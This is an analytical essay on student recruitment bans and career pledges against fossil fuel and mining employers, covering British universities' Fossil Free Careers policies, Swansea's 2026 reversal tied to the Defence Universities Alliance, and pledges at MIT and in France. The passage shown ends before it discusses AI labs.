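# Recruitment boycotts and career pledges against fossil fuel employers, and whether they could work on AI labs

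## How a recruitment boycott is meant to work

A recruitment boycott is an organised attempt to deprive an employer of new staff because of objections to what it does. Students in Britain and elsewhere have tried it against oil, gas and mining companies, as earlier generations did against weapons makers. Some critics of AI now want researchers to do the same to frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These efforts all rest on much the same reasoning, that a company needs people to do its work and they can refuse.

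Campaigners use two tools, recruitment bans and career pledges. A recruitment ban is a university's decision to deny an industry access to its careers fairs, job board, mailings and sponsorship. A career pledge is a public promise by a student or worker not to take jobs with named employers or in a named industry. A ban makes jobs less visible to students, but a student who wants to work for Shell can still apply. A pledge removes the student who signs it from Shell's pool of candidates, even if Shell still recruits on campus.

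### What the campaigns ask for

The student charity People & Planet runs Fossil Free Careers, the main British campaign for bans. According to its *About Fossil Free Careers*, the charity wants university careers services, which advise students on jobs, advertise vacancies and run careers fairs, to refuse any new relationship with an oil, gas or mining company. It also wants them to let existing relationships end when the contracts run out, and to publish an ethical careers policy stating which employers they will not work with. Universities without a careers service can instead sign People & Planet's *Fossil Free Careers Declaration*, promising to keep these industries out of any recruitment service they may offer later.

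According to People & Planet's *Action Guide*, the campaign targets 250 companies: the 200 largest fossil fuel companies and, despite the campaign's name, 50 that mine metals such as cobalt and lithium, which are used in batteries and solar panels.

Birkbeck, University of London, adopted the first such ban in September 2022, and by the charity People & Planet's own later count, 18 British universities had agreed to one. Green (2022) reported in *Birkbeck, University of London becomes first higher education institution to adopt Fossil Free Careers* that the policy barred fossil fuel companies from careers fairs, other recruitment events, the online jobs board, direct advertising and sponsorship. The policy doesn't cover one-to-one advice, so a student can still ask a careers adviser how to get into the oil industry and expect a factual answer. People & Planet stresses this exemption because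 careers staff care about impartiality and often raise it as an objection. As precedent, the charity cites its freedom of information requests, which showed that about a fifth of British university careers services already excluded some industry on ethical grounds, most often the sex industry or tobacco.

Universities can reverse recruitment bans. Swansea University introduced one in 2023 after an 18-month campaign by students and staff. In August 2026 its managers removed the exclusions for fossil fuel and arms companies but kept the one for tobacco, according to The Ecologist's *Students horrified by uni oil and arms collab*. Days earlier, Swansea had become a founding member of the Defence Universities Alliance, a scheme for closer work between universities, the defence ministry and the arms industry. The alliance's charter requires members to allow defence firms at careers events. A spokesperson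 cited the university's commitment to impartial careers support. A university cannot cancel a student's career pledge, but nobody can enforce the pledge either.

People who refuse jobs at fossil fuel companies withdraw their labour, much as universities that divest withdraw capital by selling their shares in those companies. Over three-quarters of British universities have committed to divest, and People & Planet asks them to treat the same companies as unfit recruiters too.

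### How companies find graduates, and why campaigners see a weak point

Large British employers mostly hire graduates in a yearly cycle. They advertise on their own sites and on university job boards, take stands at careers fairs, sponsor student events, and offer internships that they also use to assess candidates. The fullest figures are in *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (Lai and Hooley, 2025), which collected data from 155 employers for the Institute of Student Employers, a membership body for companies that recruit students. These employers made over 31,000 student hires in the year, from more than 1.8 million applications.

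A ban closes a useful channel, but a determined recruiter has others. Half of the interns in the survey stayed on as graduate hires, so if a company loses touch with second-year students, the effect on its graduate hiring may appear only a year or two later. On-campus events took 26% of the money that employers spent on attracting candidates, which was itself 47% of their recruitment budgets, so these events made up roughly an eighth of the total. Online marketing took more than twice as much, and a careers service controls only part of that. The Institute of Student Employers' *ISE response to Adzuna graduate vacancy figures* pointed out that some employers don't advertise at all and find candidates directly on platforms such as LinkedIn.

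Campaigners target recruitment because they think fossil fuel companies are already short of workers. In *Uni students target fossil-based industry recruitment*, Mizen, one of the charity's co-directors, argues that the workforce is ageing, that many of the jobs need highly specialist skills, and that young graduates are the obvious replacements for those who retire. Mizen cites a 2022 industry report in which almost half of the sector's recruiters in Europe called the ageing workforce and the resulting skills shortages their biggest challenge. According to the same report, one job in ten was vacant for three months or more.

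This argument is hard to reconcile with another that the campaign makes. Green told universities that oil, gas and mining are a dead end for graduates, with a net 2.5 million jobs expected to be lost even if governments only keep their existing climate promises. An industry shrinking that fast needs fewer recruits, so a shortage of them hurts it less. Both claims can be true only if people retire faster than jobs disappear, or if the shortage is limited to a few skills that the companies cannot do without.

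### Who takes the job instead

Whether a refusal harms an employer depends on who else would take the job. Suppose a restaurant has ten waiters and needs four of them on Christmas Day. Two don't celebrate Christmas and will work for ordinary pay. A third wants £20 extra, a fourth £30 and a fifth £35. The other five would not come in for less than £100. The manager offers everyone a £30 bonus and gets four waiters.

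Economists call it sorting when the people who mind a kind of work least end up doing it, as these four do. The marginal worker is the least willing person the employer still has to hire. Here that is the waiter who held out for £30, so all four get a £30 bonus. If the five most reluctant waiters sign a pledge never to work at Christmas, nothing changes, because none of them was coming in anyway. If the waiter who wanted £20 signs as well, the restaurant hires the one who wanted £35 instead. The shift still runs, and the bonus rises by £5. This is replacement, the hiring of someone else for a post that a refuser turned down or left.

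A recruitment boycott deprives a company of labour only if it reaches people who would otherwise have taken a job there. The people most likely to sign a pledge against an oil company are presumably those who dislike oil companies most, and many of them would never have applied, though their signatures may still send a message. A boycott is also more effective when few others can do the work. A restaurant can replace a waiter, but it may have to close for the day if its only cook refuses to work.

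### Four ways a refusal could hurt an employer

The most direct effect of a boycott is that fewer people apply. Applications to the boycotted companies would fall compared with those to similar employers. If the boycott went far enough, posts would also stay open for longer or remain empty, and more candidates would turn down offers. British employers have little trouble recruiting graduates by any of these measures. Lai and Hooley found that employers received an average of 140 applications for each graduate vacancy and filled 97% of their graduate posts, and that 86% of graduates who received an offer accepted it. Competition for graduate jobs has not eased since. Brooks (2026), in *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up*, reported 141 applications per job for 2026, up from 86 in 2023. If half of all applicants boycotted an average employer, about 70 would remain for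 each post, nearly twice the 38 that employers received two decades ago. These averages overstate employers' choice, because one student may send dozens of applications, many applicants are unsuitable, and a company looking for a reservoir engineer does not have 140 to choose from.

A fall in the number of graduates joining an industry does not by itself show that graduates are refusing to work there, because companies may have wanted fewer. People & Planet reports that the number of British graduates taking oil and gas jobs fell by 61% between 2013 and 2017, and presents this as part of a turn against the industry. But the oil price collapsed in 2014, and companies cut jobs. In Lai and Hooley's survey, energy, engineering and industrial employers together hired 16% fewer graduates in 2024/25 than a year earlier, while applications per vacancy rose across all the employers surveyed. To distinguish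 a refusal by graduates from a cut in hiring, researchers need to know how many posts companies tried to fill.

A boycott may also leave an employer filling as many posts as before, but with weaker recruits. The loss would show in lower grades, fewer hires from the most demanding courses, longer training and more complaints from managers. Among employers in general, 46% said in 2025 that they could almost always find graduates of the quality they needed, and another 47% said they often could. Lower entry requirements at an oil company would prove little by themselves, since British employers as a group have moved away from strict grade thresholds over the years. The requirements would have to fall faster there than elsewhere to suggest that a boycott was having an effect.

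An employer can avoid both problems by paying more. The extra pay it must offer for the same work and skills because people dislike working for it is a wage premium. Economists have measured how much pay workers will give up to avoid an employer they think harmful. Evidence of a premium would be a pay gap between oil companies and other employers of the same kind of graduate that widens as the industry's reputation worsens. High pay alone is not enough evidence, because oil companies also pay for danger, months on remote sites and rare skills, and in good years they have plenty of money to share. Some of the cost may also be in recruitment budgets instead of salaries. People & Planet believes that the companies already spend vast sums on reaching students. In the 2025 survey, the typical cost of recruiting a graduate was £2,600 and the typical starting salary was £33,000, so a company could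 double what it spends on finding each recruit for about 8% of one year's pay.

A company short of applicants can leave posts empty, lower its standards or raise its offer, so a study that tracks only vacancies will miss the effect on a company that filled its posts by paying more.

A boycott can also damage an industry's public standing, even if every post is still filled. Campaigners often speak of an industry's "social licence", the informal public acceptance that lets it operate without much interference. Mizen expects a ban to harm the companies' reputation as well as their capacity to operate, on the grounds that a stand at a careers fair makes an oil company look like any other respectable employer. The loss might show up in opinion polls, students' rankings of employers, copycat decisions by other institutions, and eventually the votes of politicians who no longer see a risk in opposing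 the industry. This effect is the hardest of the four to establish, because universities tend to ban industries that are already unpopular. A ban may therefore be a result of lost standing as much as a cause of it, so it matters a great deal which came first.

### Leaving or complaining

Some students who share the campaign's view of oil companies would rather join one and try to change it. The usual terms for this choice, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). His later *Exit and voice* (2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. Resigning from a company or refusing to join it is exit, while an engineer who stays and argues against a new oilfield is using voice.

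Hirschman did not regard exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) as strict alternatives. A complaint carries more weight when it comes from someone who could leave. But exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go, and he worried that an organisation may lose its sharpest critics just when it needs them. Sorting has the same effect on a boycotted company, because if everyone who worries about the climate stays away, the company will hire people who don't.

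People & Planet's *Common FAQS* argues that no number of well-meaning graduates could turn fossil fuel companies around from within in the time available. As evidence, the charity says that Shell put just 1% of its long-term investment into low-carbon energy between 2010 and 2018. That is a fair reason to doubt that a new recruit would have much say, but it doesn't show that refusing to work there would bring change any faster. The charity's case for that rests on its view that the companies are desperate for staff.

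An employer may never notice a quiet refusal. A recruiter with 140 applications cannot tell that another student considered applying and decided against it, let alone why. Pledges and bans make the refusal public and give the reason, which adds some voice to exit. The students who campaign for bans also use voice within their university. They stay enrolled and press it, through petitions and negotiations, to break with the companies.

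The effect one person can have by refusing a job, or by taking it and pushing for change, depends largely on how hard they are to replace. A junior recruit with common skills is easy to replace and has little influence inside the company. Refusals by specialists with rare skills would hurt an employer more, but these specialists are often also the people with the best chance of being heard if they stay.

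## British universities that barred oil, gas and mining recruiters

British students were disrupting oil and mining recruitment before anyone asked universities for a formal ban. In 2019 students at Sheffield forced BP and ExxonMobil out of a careers fair with a noisy sit-in, and students at Oxford blockaded a hotel where the mining company Glencore was holding a recruitment event, according to Euronews (2022). But a recruiter forced out by a sit-in can book a stand again the next year. When People & Planet launched Fossil Free Careers in July 2021, it asked universities for written policies that would still apply after the protesters had left.

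Swansea University Students' Union's *Fossil Free Careers Motion passes at latest forum* sets out the three demands that students there endorsed in 2022, which People & Planet still makes. The charity drew up its list of 250 target companies with the London Mining Network. The 200 fossil fuel companies on it come from the Carbon Underground 200, which ranks companies by the carbon in the coal, oil and gas reserves they own. Contractors that drill wells or survey the seabed for oil companies own no reserves, so a ban based on this list does not cover them, although they hire many of the same engineers.

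Both big national unions in higher education back the campaign. The National Union of Students endorsed it in February 2022 and the University and College Union, which represents staff, followed that June, according to Wonkhe's *Campaigning for careers to go fossil free*. FE News reported that the staff union's motion came from its committee for academic-related and professional services staff. These staff include careers service workers, who would have to run such a policy. By April 2025, 22 students' unions had passed motions of support. A students' union can keep oil companies out of its own buildings and events, but it can only lobby the university's careers service.

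Campaigners cite as precedents the 20 careers services that, by Green's count, excluded tobacco companies, and some that turned away gambling firms, according to People & Planet's *Frequently Asked Questions*. These cases show that careers services turn away lawful employers on ethical grounds, but they are weaker evidence that a ban on oil companies would be painless. Hardly any degree course prepares students for the tobacco industry, whereas geology and chemical engineering departments have long sent graduates into oil and mining.

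### Birkbeck and the next three

Birkbeck was the first British university to agree to stop its careers department working with oil, gas and mining companies, and it put up almost no resistance. A campus climate group of about 250 students and staff had spent three years failing to get the university to divest fully from fossil fuels. When the group asked the careers department to stop working with these companies, the department's acting head said he was willing. In an article for the political website Bright Green, the campaigners recalled that they put the news in a long list of updates to their members and to the charity People & Planet, and that "it wasn't even the first bullet point". They learned from the charity that Birkbeck was the first.

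Under a new policy, Birkbeck's careers service, which serves 14,000 students, would "not hold relationships of any kind with oil, gas or mining companies", according to FE News' *FIRST university ends fossil fuel recruitment*. A Birkbeck careers consultant said staff were proud to reduce students' exposure to those industries.

Birkbeck later changed that wording. Colin Church, chief executive of the professional body IOM3 (the Institute of Materials, Minerals and Mining), wrote to Birkbeck's vice-chancellor to argue that a boycott of mining companies would hinder action on climate change, because low-carbon technology needs metals. According to IOM3, Birkbeck responded by removing every reference to oil, gas and mining companies, although the institute's complaint was about mining. Birkbeck now refuses to work with companies "that have not demonstrated a commitment to positive environmental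 and ethical business models", a test that also appears in its *Employer partnerships*. The careers office therefore has to judge each company, and an oil company that also builds wind farms can argue that it passes.

People & Planet seems to have stopped counting Birkbeck after this, without announcing it. In June 2023 Bishop Grosseteste University in Lincoln barred the industry's recruiters, and People & Planet's *Fourth UK university bans fossil fuel recruitment on campus* (2023) listed three predecessors, not including Birkbeck.

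The University of Bedfordshire, the University of the Arts London and Wrexham Glyndwr University had all adopted their policies by December 2022. They are "post-92" universities, which gained the title in or after the 1992 reforms, and together they had more than 46,500 students, according to People & Planet's *Three more UK universities break ties with fossil fuel recruiters* (2022). Their managers described the bans as a small part of wider efforts. Wrexham's director of operations tied the policy to the Welsh Government's aim of a net-zero public sector by 2030. The University of the Arts London's statement was mostly about unpaid internships and mentioned fossil fuels only in its last sentence, which concerned the university's temping agency. One reader commented under the charity's announcement that a ban seemed easy for universities with no courses in energy, engineering, geology or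 mining.

### From four universities to 18

The table follows the count in People & Planet's announcements, including the point at which Birkbeck drops out.

| Date | Universities with a ban | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 1 | Birkbeck |
| December 2022 | 4 | Bedfordshire, University of the Arts London and Wrexham Glyndwr join |
| June 2023 | 4 | Bishop Grosseteste joins, Birkbeck no longer counted |
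| Later in 2023 | 6 | University for the Creative Arts among the new members |
| November 2023 | 7 | Swansea |
| July 2024 | 8 | Goldsmiths |
| December 2024 | 10 | Aberystwyth |
| Early 2025 | 11 | Arts University Bournemouth |
| May 2025 | 12 | Roehampton |
| December 2025 | 18 | Bath Spa and South Wales among the new members |

The figure of 18 comes from People & Planet's annual league table, which ranks universities on environmental and ethical criteria. In *Manchester Metropolitan University Tops Ranking of 147 UK Universities* (2025), the charity reported eight new bans in a year and put the total at 12% of the sector. Its main campaign page gives a total of only 12, most likely because nobody has updated it since Roehampton joined. The page also still carries a claim that none of the universities that have promised to divest has a policy against fossil fuel recruiters, which cannot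 have been true for years.

The number of universities with bans at the end of 2026 is uncertain. Swansea has since dropped its ban, which would leave 17 if no other university had adopted or dropped one. People & Planet published its last table on 11 December 2025 and had not released the next by early December 2026, though the University of Cambridge's *People and Planet* page already had information for the 2026-27 assessment.

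The league table also partly explains why universities adopt these policies. Excluding all fossil fuel companies earns a university half of the marks for careers and recruitment, according to People & Planet's *Ethical Careers and Recruitment*. Excluding mining companies earns another 10%, arms companies 10% and tobacco companies 5%. A policy that has clear ethical criteria but names no industry, like Birkbeck's revised one, earns none of those marks, though it can earn a few others. Some universities base performance targets for their sustainability staff on the table, according to *Using the university league*, People & Planet's guide for student campaigners. A university that oil companies seldom visit can therefore improve its score by barring them and lose almost nothing. Bath Spa rose 45 places to second in the year it barred fossil fuel recruiters, but it also ruled out investing in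 companies that profit from border control, and careers and recruitment is only one of the table's 14 criteria.

### Who joined, and who supplies the engineers

The 12% of universities that have joined probably produce less than 12% of the graduates whom oil companies want. Among them, the University of the Arts London, the University for the Creative Arts and Arts University Bournemouth teach mainly art and design, and Goldsmiths is best known for the arts and social sciences. Others are small. Wales is overrepresented, since half of its institutions had made the commitment by December 2025. None of the universities known to have a ban belongs to the Russell Group, the association of 24 large research universities.

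A few do train people the industry might hire. The University of South Wales began as the South Wales and Monmouthshire School of Mines. Swansea has a large engineering faculty, and was probably the most valuable of these universities to an oil company until it changed its mind. But the campaign hasn't yet won over the universities that matter most to recruiters. In April 2025 the students' unions of University College London (UCL) and Bath voted to back the campaign and lobby for a ban, though neither university had adopted one. People & Planet's *UCL and Bath Students' Unions Vote to Cut Ties* (2025) described both universities as historic strongholds of oil and gas recruitment, with large engineering departments. Aberdeen, a leading centre for petroleum studies, decided in 2021 to sell its investments in companies that extract fossil fuels, but it isn't known to have a recruitment ban.

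People & Planet has not published the total number of students or graduates covered. If a third of the 46,500 students at the three universities that joined in December 2022 finish each year, about 15,000 leave annually. This figure is a poor measure of the effect on oil companies, because most of these graduates would never have applied to one.

The universities with the least to lose from a ban were the most likely to agree to one, just as the people who most dislike oil companies are the most likely to sign a pledge against them. Managers' accounts fit this. Students at Goldsmiths campaigned for 18 months, but a spokesman quoted in London News Online's *Goldsmiths bans fossil fuel and arms recruitment after 18 months* said there had been "broad agreement from the outset". A ban at UCL or Bath would be a much better test of whether bans can reduce the number of engineers who apply to these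 companies.

### What a policy forbids and what it leaves alone

The strictest policies cover nearly every channel the careers service controls. Mallam-Hassam's *Goldsmiths Sustainable Careers Policy* requires the careers service to "restrict all job vacancies from oil, gas, mining, arms, or tobacco companies" on its two online platforms, with no exceptions. It also bars fossil fuel, arms and tobacco companies from the service's careers fairs, in person or online. The clause on fairs doesn't mention mining companies, so on a literal reading they could attend a fair but not advertise a job on the platforms.

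Other policies are looser. The University of Stirling's *Should fossil fuel recruiters be welcome at career fairs?* (2024) describes a compromise under which fossil fuel, mining, arms and tobacco companies may not attend careers events on campus. The University of South Wales bars companies on the Carbon Underground 200 from advertising, but warns that third parties may occasionally upload related vacancies to its jobs board. The University of Wales Trinity Saint David promises only that its careers service will "look to" stop working with fossil fuel companies, "particularly" those that mine coal or extract oil from tar sands.

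To earn full marks in the league table, a university must exclude every department and subsidiary of a listed company. People & Planet does not accept a university continuing to work with, say, an oil company's corporate social responsibility team. Under this rule, an oil company could not recruit at a fair, even for its offshore wind business, so a student who wants to build wind turbines would lose a possible employer.

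Under all of these policies, students can still ask an adviser about the industry and apply to it directly. The bans also do not normally cover academic departments, where professors may have research partners in the industry and can recommend students informally. For a student on a specialist geology course, these contacts may matter more than the careers fair.

### The objections and the replies

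Careers staff most often object that they have to be impartial. Most British careers services belong to a professional body, the Graduate Futures Institute, which was long called the Association of Graduate Careers Advisory Services (AGCAS). Under its code, members should build impartiality into "the design and delivery of career development services" so that students are free to choose their own paths. Lynsey Joyce, head of work-based learning at Stirling, said the service couldn't make decisions for students or take away their choices. People & Planet replies that impartiality is a duty of advisers when they meet students, and that a ban doesn't affect what they may say.

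Universities have drawn opposite conclusions from the code. Goldsmiths described its ban as compliant with it, and the University of Greenwich cites it in the same document that excludes fossil fuel and mining companies. Swansea's 2026 policy, which let oil companies back in, cites the code's successor. The disagreement is over whether a careers fair is guidance or advertising. If it is guidance, the service should give every lawful industry a chance to attend. But then a ban on tobacco companies also breaks the code, and so perhaps does the common practice of giving green employers special prominence. The University of Warwick's *Employer engagement guidance* promises impartial advice and rules out tobacco companies, and apparently no one has found this contradictory. In practice, then, careers services already accept that they can exclude some employers and still give impartial advice.

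A ban still steers students, because many never book an appointment with a careers adviser and form their idea of the available jobs from emails, posters and the employers at careers fairs. Companies pay for this exposure to students, and campaigners want to end it for the same reason.

Critics of Birkbeck's ban complained that it took a decision away from students. Energy Voice, a news site for the energy industry, noted that Birkbeck ran 12 geology courses and quoted an industry professional who said that their students would pay the same fees and meet fewer recruiters. The charity People & Planet answers that a student who wants an oil job can still discuss it with an adviser and take one. It also argues that oil companies depend on their relationships with universities to stay in business, and that closing the "pipelines" would seriously weaken them. These two arguments are hard to reconcile,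 because a ban can deprive the companies of recruits only if it changes some students' choices.

The two claims can be partly reconciled. A ban hardly affects a student who has wanted to be a petroleum engineer since school, but it may affect an undecided student who would have talked to BP because it was there. Any influence the campaign has on labour supply must come from changing the careers of these undecided students, and the campaign would do better to defend that effect than to deny it. The students with most to lose are probably those without relatives or friends in the industry, who rely more on the university to introduce them to employers.

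The campaigners argue that they are protecting students from careers with poor prospects. Green estimated that oil, gas and mining would lose a net four million jobs if the world reaches net zero by 2050, and predicted that the industry would vanish within the working lives of current graduates. The industry replies that it will last longer, and Energy Voice cited an estimate by the government's climate advisers that oil and gas will remain in the British energy mix beyond 2050. Jonathan Redfern, a professor of petroleum geoscience at Manchester, said that the same companies were the main funders of research into capturing and storing carbon dioxide, and were also critical to hydrogen and geothermal energy.

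Neither forecast settles what a careers service should do. A graduate who joins an oil company for five years and then moves to an offshore wind developer may have chosen well, even if oil is finished by 2060. Universities also let many other insecure industries recruit, including journalism and the performing arts. If students underestimate the risk, an adviser could tell them about it. The economic argument may help persuade a cautious manager, but the case for exclusion depends on the harm the companies do.

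The free speech objection is weaker. A careers fair has a limited number of stands, and the organisers choose who gets them. The University of Cambridge chooses based on student demand, whether an employer has other ways to meet students, and the need for a balanced range of organisations. People & Planet argues that no company has a right to be one of the few that a university promotes. Excluding an employer for its ethics is different from excluding it for lack of space, but a company barred from advertising jobs through a careers office can still publish its views, and a student society can still invite its chief executive to a debate.

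The critics have had most success on mining. In November 2023 six industry and professional bodies, including IOM3, sent universities an open letter about the importance of minerals and mining. The Mineral Products Association's *Open letter to university leaders advocates the importance of materials, minerals* (2023) quotes Kirsty Benham, head of the Critical Minerals Association, who said that Britain needs people trained in geosciences, engineering and metallurgy to develop its own supplies of critical minerals. Solar panels, batteries and power lines need copper, nickel, lithium and cobalt, which have to be mined. A policy that keeps graduates out of mining for the sake of the climate could slow the move away from fossil fuels.

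People & Planet accepts that the metals are needed but accuses mining companies of using that need to justify a huge expansion. Its case against them is more about people than carbon. It says that mines for coal and cobalt alike displace communities and poison their land and water, and that people who resist often face violence. That is a serious argument against many mining companies, but it doesn't show where the metals should come from or why the mines would be better run without graduates from British universities. A ban limited to companies with poor human rights records would fit the complaint more closely. The University of South Wales has gone some way towards this by excluding mining operations that raise significant environmental or human rights concerns.

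### Swansea's ban and its removal

Swansea's students' union voted to support the campaign in March 2022, and the local branch of the staff union also backed it. The head of the careers service approved the new policy in June 2023, and the campaigners announced their victory that November in People & Planet's *Swansea University bans oil and gas recruitment* (2023).

In its 2023 *Our Ethical Careers Policy*, Swansea University's careers service made two promises. It would not knowingly run marketing campaigns for jobs that contribute to the harmful effects of the fossil fuel, mining, arms and tobacco industries. It would also keep oil, gas, tar sands and tobacco companies out of its careers fairs and employer events, and reject any of their vacancies that staff had to approve by hand. The second promise did not cover arms or mining companies, so an arms manufacturer could take a stand at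 a Swansea careers fair for as long as the policy was in force. The campaigners were still pressing the university to extend the ban to mining.

The university removed both promises from the new version, except as they apply to tobacco. The Ecologist reported the change on 4 August 2026 and said it came days after the mid-July launch of the Defence Universities Alliance, so the university probably made it before the end of July. A member of staff told the magazine that the decision was a step in the wrong direction for a university that prides itself on its contribution to global health and wellbeing. Josie Mizen of People & Planet called it "absolutely shameful".

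Under its revised ethical careers policy, Swansea University reserves the right to turn away employers that post misleading advertisements, break the law, pay only by commission or endanger students. It says it will give organisations that do social and environmental good extra promotion beyond the usual job board and fairs, and it still cites the climate emergency as a reason for having the policy. The university has moved from excluding companies it considered harmful to giving extra help to those it considers good, while letting others recruit.

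Swansea's public explanation was its commitment to impartial careers support, and the policy cites the professional body's rule in support. This is not a full explanation, because the same body's code did not prevent Goldsmiths or Greenwich from barring oil companies, and Swansea's own ban was in force for about three years without any reported threat to its accreditation. Swansea also kept its ban on tobacco companies, citing the Welsh Government's commitment to a smoke-free Wales. That distinction has some merit, but the Welsh Government also has a commitment on carbon emissions, which Wrexham cited in support of a ban on oil companies.

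### What the defence alliance required

The Ministry of Defence announced the alliance in September 2025 and invited applications in April 2026. It planned for up to 20 founding members but accepted 35 of almost 100 applications, and a defence minister launched the scheme in Manchester on 13 July (Times Higher Education, *Universities join new UK 'defence alliance' to boost research*, 2026). Membership brings no money for now. Funding reserved for members, or easier for them to win, may follow, according to ministry guidance quoted in Pashby's *Activists call out Labour's 'dangerous militarisation of higher education'* (2026). That possibility could be a strong reason for a university short of money to join.

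The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Charter* (2026) has two clauses on careers services, though none on oil, gas or mining. Members must ensure that careers in defence "are promoted as part of a balanced portfolio of impartial careers guidance". They must also let defence firms and the armed forces into careers events and support their attendance.

The first of these clauses conflicts with Swansea's 2023 policy. The university could hardly promise the ministry to promote defence careers while promising its students not to market jobs in the arms industry. The clause on careers events didn't conflict with the policy, because Swansea had never kept arms companies out of its fairs. Swansea could have met the charter by deleting the word "arms" from one sentence, leaving its ban on oil and gas companies unchanged.

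The order of events is consistent with the alliance having had some part in the change. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Membership Application Guidance* (2026) required universities to state their willingness to meet the charter's obligations when they applied. Swansea's managers therefore knew about the conflict weeks or months before the announcement, and had a reason to resolve it at about the time they did. This is good circumstantial evidence for the arms clause, but much weaker for the oil and gas ban, which the university had no obligation to change.

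The two could still be connected in several ways. Once managers had dropped one exclusion in the name of impartiality, they may have found it awkward to defend another. Or they may have wanted better relations with industry, and joined the alliance and readmitted the oil companies for that reason. The new policy opens by describing Swansea as "founded by industry, for industry". It could also be a coincidence, because the careers service reviews the policy every year and had to rewrite parts of it eventually. The university's spokesperson defended its membership of the alliance as a source of new opportunities for collaboration and skills, but did not link it to the careers policy. The minutes of the Student Futures Board, which oversees the policy, might show who proposed the change and why.

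There doesn't seem to be a second case. The Henry Royce Institute's *Boost for skills and research as 35 universities across the UK partner* (2026) lists all the founding members, and Swansea is the only one known to have had a ban on fossil fuel recruiters. UCL and Bath are on the list but had no ban to drop. Warwick, also a member, still excluded tobacco companies in June 2026, and the charter gives it no reason to change that.

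The alliance may yet put the same choice to other universities. The Ministry of Defence intends to reopen applications once the founders have settled how the scheme will work, according to its *Apply to become a founding member of the Defence Universities Alliance*. Goldsmiths, Stirling, Roehampton and Arts University Bournemouth all bar arms companies from their careers fairs, so none of them could honour the charter without rewriting its policy. Goldsmiths added arms companies to its policy after pro-Palestinian students occupied the campus for almost a month in 2024, and People & Planet celebrated the joining of the two causes in *Goldsmiths University Ends Fossil Fuel and Arms Recruitment On Campus* (2024). Combining them brought in more supporters, but a university under pressure to readmit arms companies now has to reopen the document that keeps oil companies out. People & Planet has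 signed a joint statement urging universities not to join the alliance, published on the Stop the War Coalition's *Condemning the Defence Universities Alliance* page, among other places.

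## Graduates who pledged not to work for fossil fuel companies

Students who cannot get their university to ban oil recruiters, or who lose a ban as Swansea's did, can still refuse the jobs themselves. American students were making public promises about their future work decades before the British campaign for bans. The Graduation Pledge of Social and Environmental Responsibility began in 1987 at Humboldt State University in California. Signers promise to weigh the "social and environmental consequences" of any job they consider, and to try to improve any organisation they work for. UC San Diego's *Green Grads Pledge* still uses the same wording. It doesn't rule out any employer, so a signer could join ExxonMobil if she had thought about the consequences and meant to try to improve the company.

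By 2003 more than 130 colleges and schools were taking part, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Students pledge to behave responsibly beyond the classroom*, and signers pinned green ribbons to their graduation robes. Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of what they did next. Supporters describe graduates who turned down jobs, and others who started recycling schemes at work or talked their employers out of harmful contracts. These people might have done the same without signing, and testing that would require comparing signers with classmates who held similar views but didn't sign.

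The newspaper suggested to Neil Wollman, the psychology professor who coordinated the pledge, that the signers might be students who already thought about such things. Wollman replied that a million people graduate every year, so even a minority of them could have an influence. His reply is about how many people might sign, and doesn't show that signing changes what any of them do.

### The pledge at MIT

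The Climate Conscious Career Pledge is much stricter. MIT Divest, a student group that wanted the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to sell its fossil fuel investments, launched it in June 2021, after MIT published a new climate plan without a commitment to divest. Signers promise to "neither pursue nor accept any positions in the fossil fuel industry", according to the group's *Sign the Climate Conscious Career Pledge!*. MIT Divest defined the industry as companies whose main business is finding, extracting, producing or transporting coal, oil or gas. Its examples include BP, Eni, ExxonMobil, Gazprom, Shell, Total, the coal company Peabody, the pipeline operator TC Energy and any state-owned coal or oil company.

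The MIT list also includes Schlumberger, which drills and surveys for oil companies. People & Planet's list leaves out such contractors, so the MIT definition is more complete for an engineering student. It still leaves out banks, consultancies and software companies that work for the oil industry. Signers also promise to work only for companies in line with the Paris climate agreement, which might rule out some of these employers, but they promise this only "to the best of my ability" and nobody has listed which companies comply.

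The students cited MIT's refusal to divest as a reason for the pledge, and hoped to send a message to both the university and the companies. But signers would still have been bound if MIT had divested, and an oil company could have released them only by changing its main business. At the same time, MIT Divest launched a second pledge, not to donate to MIT until it divested. MIT could have met that demand, though most students had little money to donate yet.

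Few MIT students were heading for the fossil fuel industry anyway. In *MIT Divest releases Climate Conscious Pledges*, an open letter in the student newspaper The Tech, two members of the group acknowledged that only 4% of undergraduates took jobs in energy and utilities, although ExxonMobil, Schlumberger and Shell were among the top employers in that sector. The pledge could therefore have kept fewer than 4% of the graduates who found work out of the fossil fuel industry, because that figure also includes people who went to electricity companies. The group also excused students who could not afford to refuse a job.

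MIT Divest doesn't appear to have published how many people signed or where they went to work. The pledge is still on its website, but there is little sign that anyone has campaigned for it since.

### The French manifesto of 2018

French students gathered far more signatures for a vaguer promise. In September 2018, a small group from the business school HEC Paris, the engineering schools École Polytechnique and CentraleSupélec, the agronomy school AgroParisTech and the École normale supérieure published a "student manifesto for an ecological awakening". These are grandes écoles, the selective schools that train much of France's business and government elite. About 30,000 students signed within weeks, and the total later passed 33,000.

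The manifesto, which the group Pour un réveil écologique still hosts, commits signers to "turning to employers that abide by the demands set out in this manifesto". But the demands are very general. The manifesto calls for companies to put ecology at the heart of their organisation and activities, and for the economy to slow down. The students named no employer or industry, and conceded on the signing page that they proposed no concrete actions.

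The organisers described it in different ways. In an article for HEC Stories, the business school's alumni magazine, Rebeca Doctors said its message to companies was that they should change their strategy or graduates of prestigious schools would not work for them. In the same article, another organiser, Pierre Forges, said that the group did not tell people what to do and certainly had no blacklist.

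Its later work was closer to Forges's description. *Refuser de travailler pour les entreprises polluantes* (Delozière, Le Lann and colleagues, 2021), a sociological study of the signers, found that journalists first took the manifesto for a call to boycott, while the organisers preferred to say they were helping signers choose. The organisers questioned executives and published the answers, circulated estimates of companies' carbon footprints, and publicly criticised only the companies that would not answer.

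By the time of the HEC article in 2019, the organisers had held about 20 meetings with companies, mostly with heads of personnel and sustainability, and a few with chief executives. Some companies told them they had problems recruiting or keeping young graduates. The head of a large airline accepted that flying harms the climate, but said a company could not be expected to turn away customers who would simply fly with a rival. That is a good answer to a student who wants the airline to shrink by itself. A threat to withhold graduates from every airline at once, which the manifesto did not make, might have been harder to answer.

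### Speeches and the dispute at École Polytechnique

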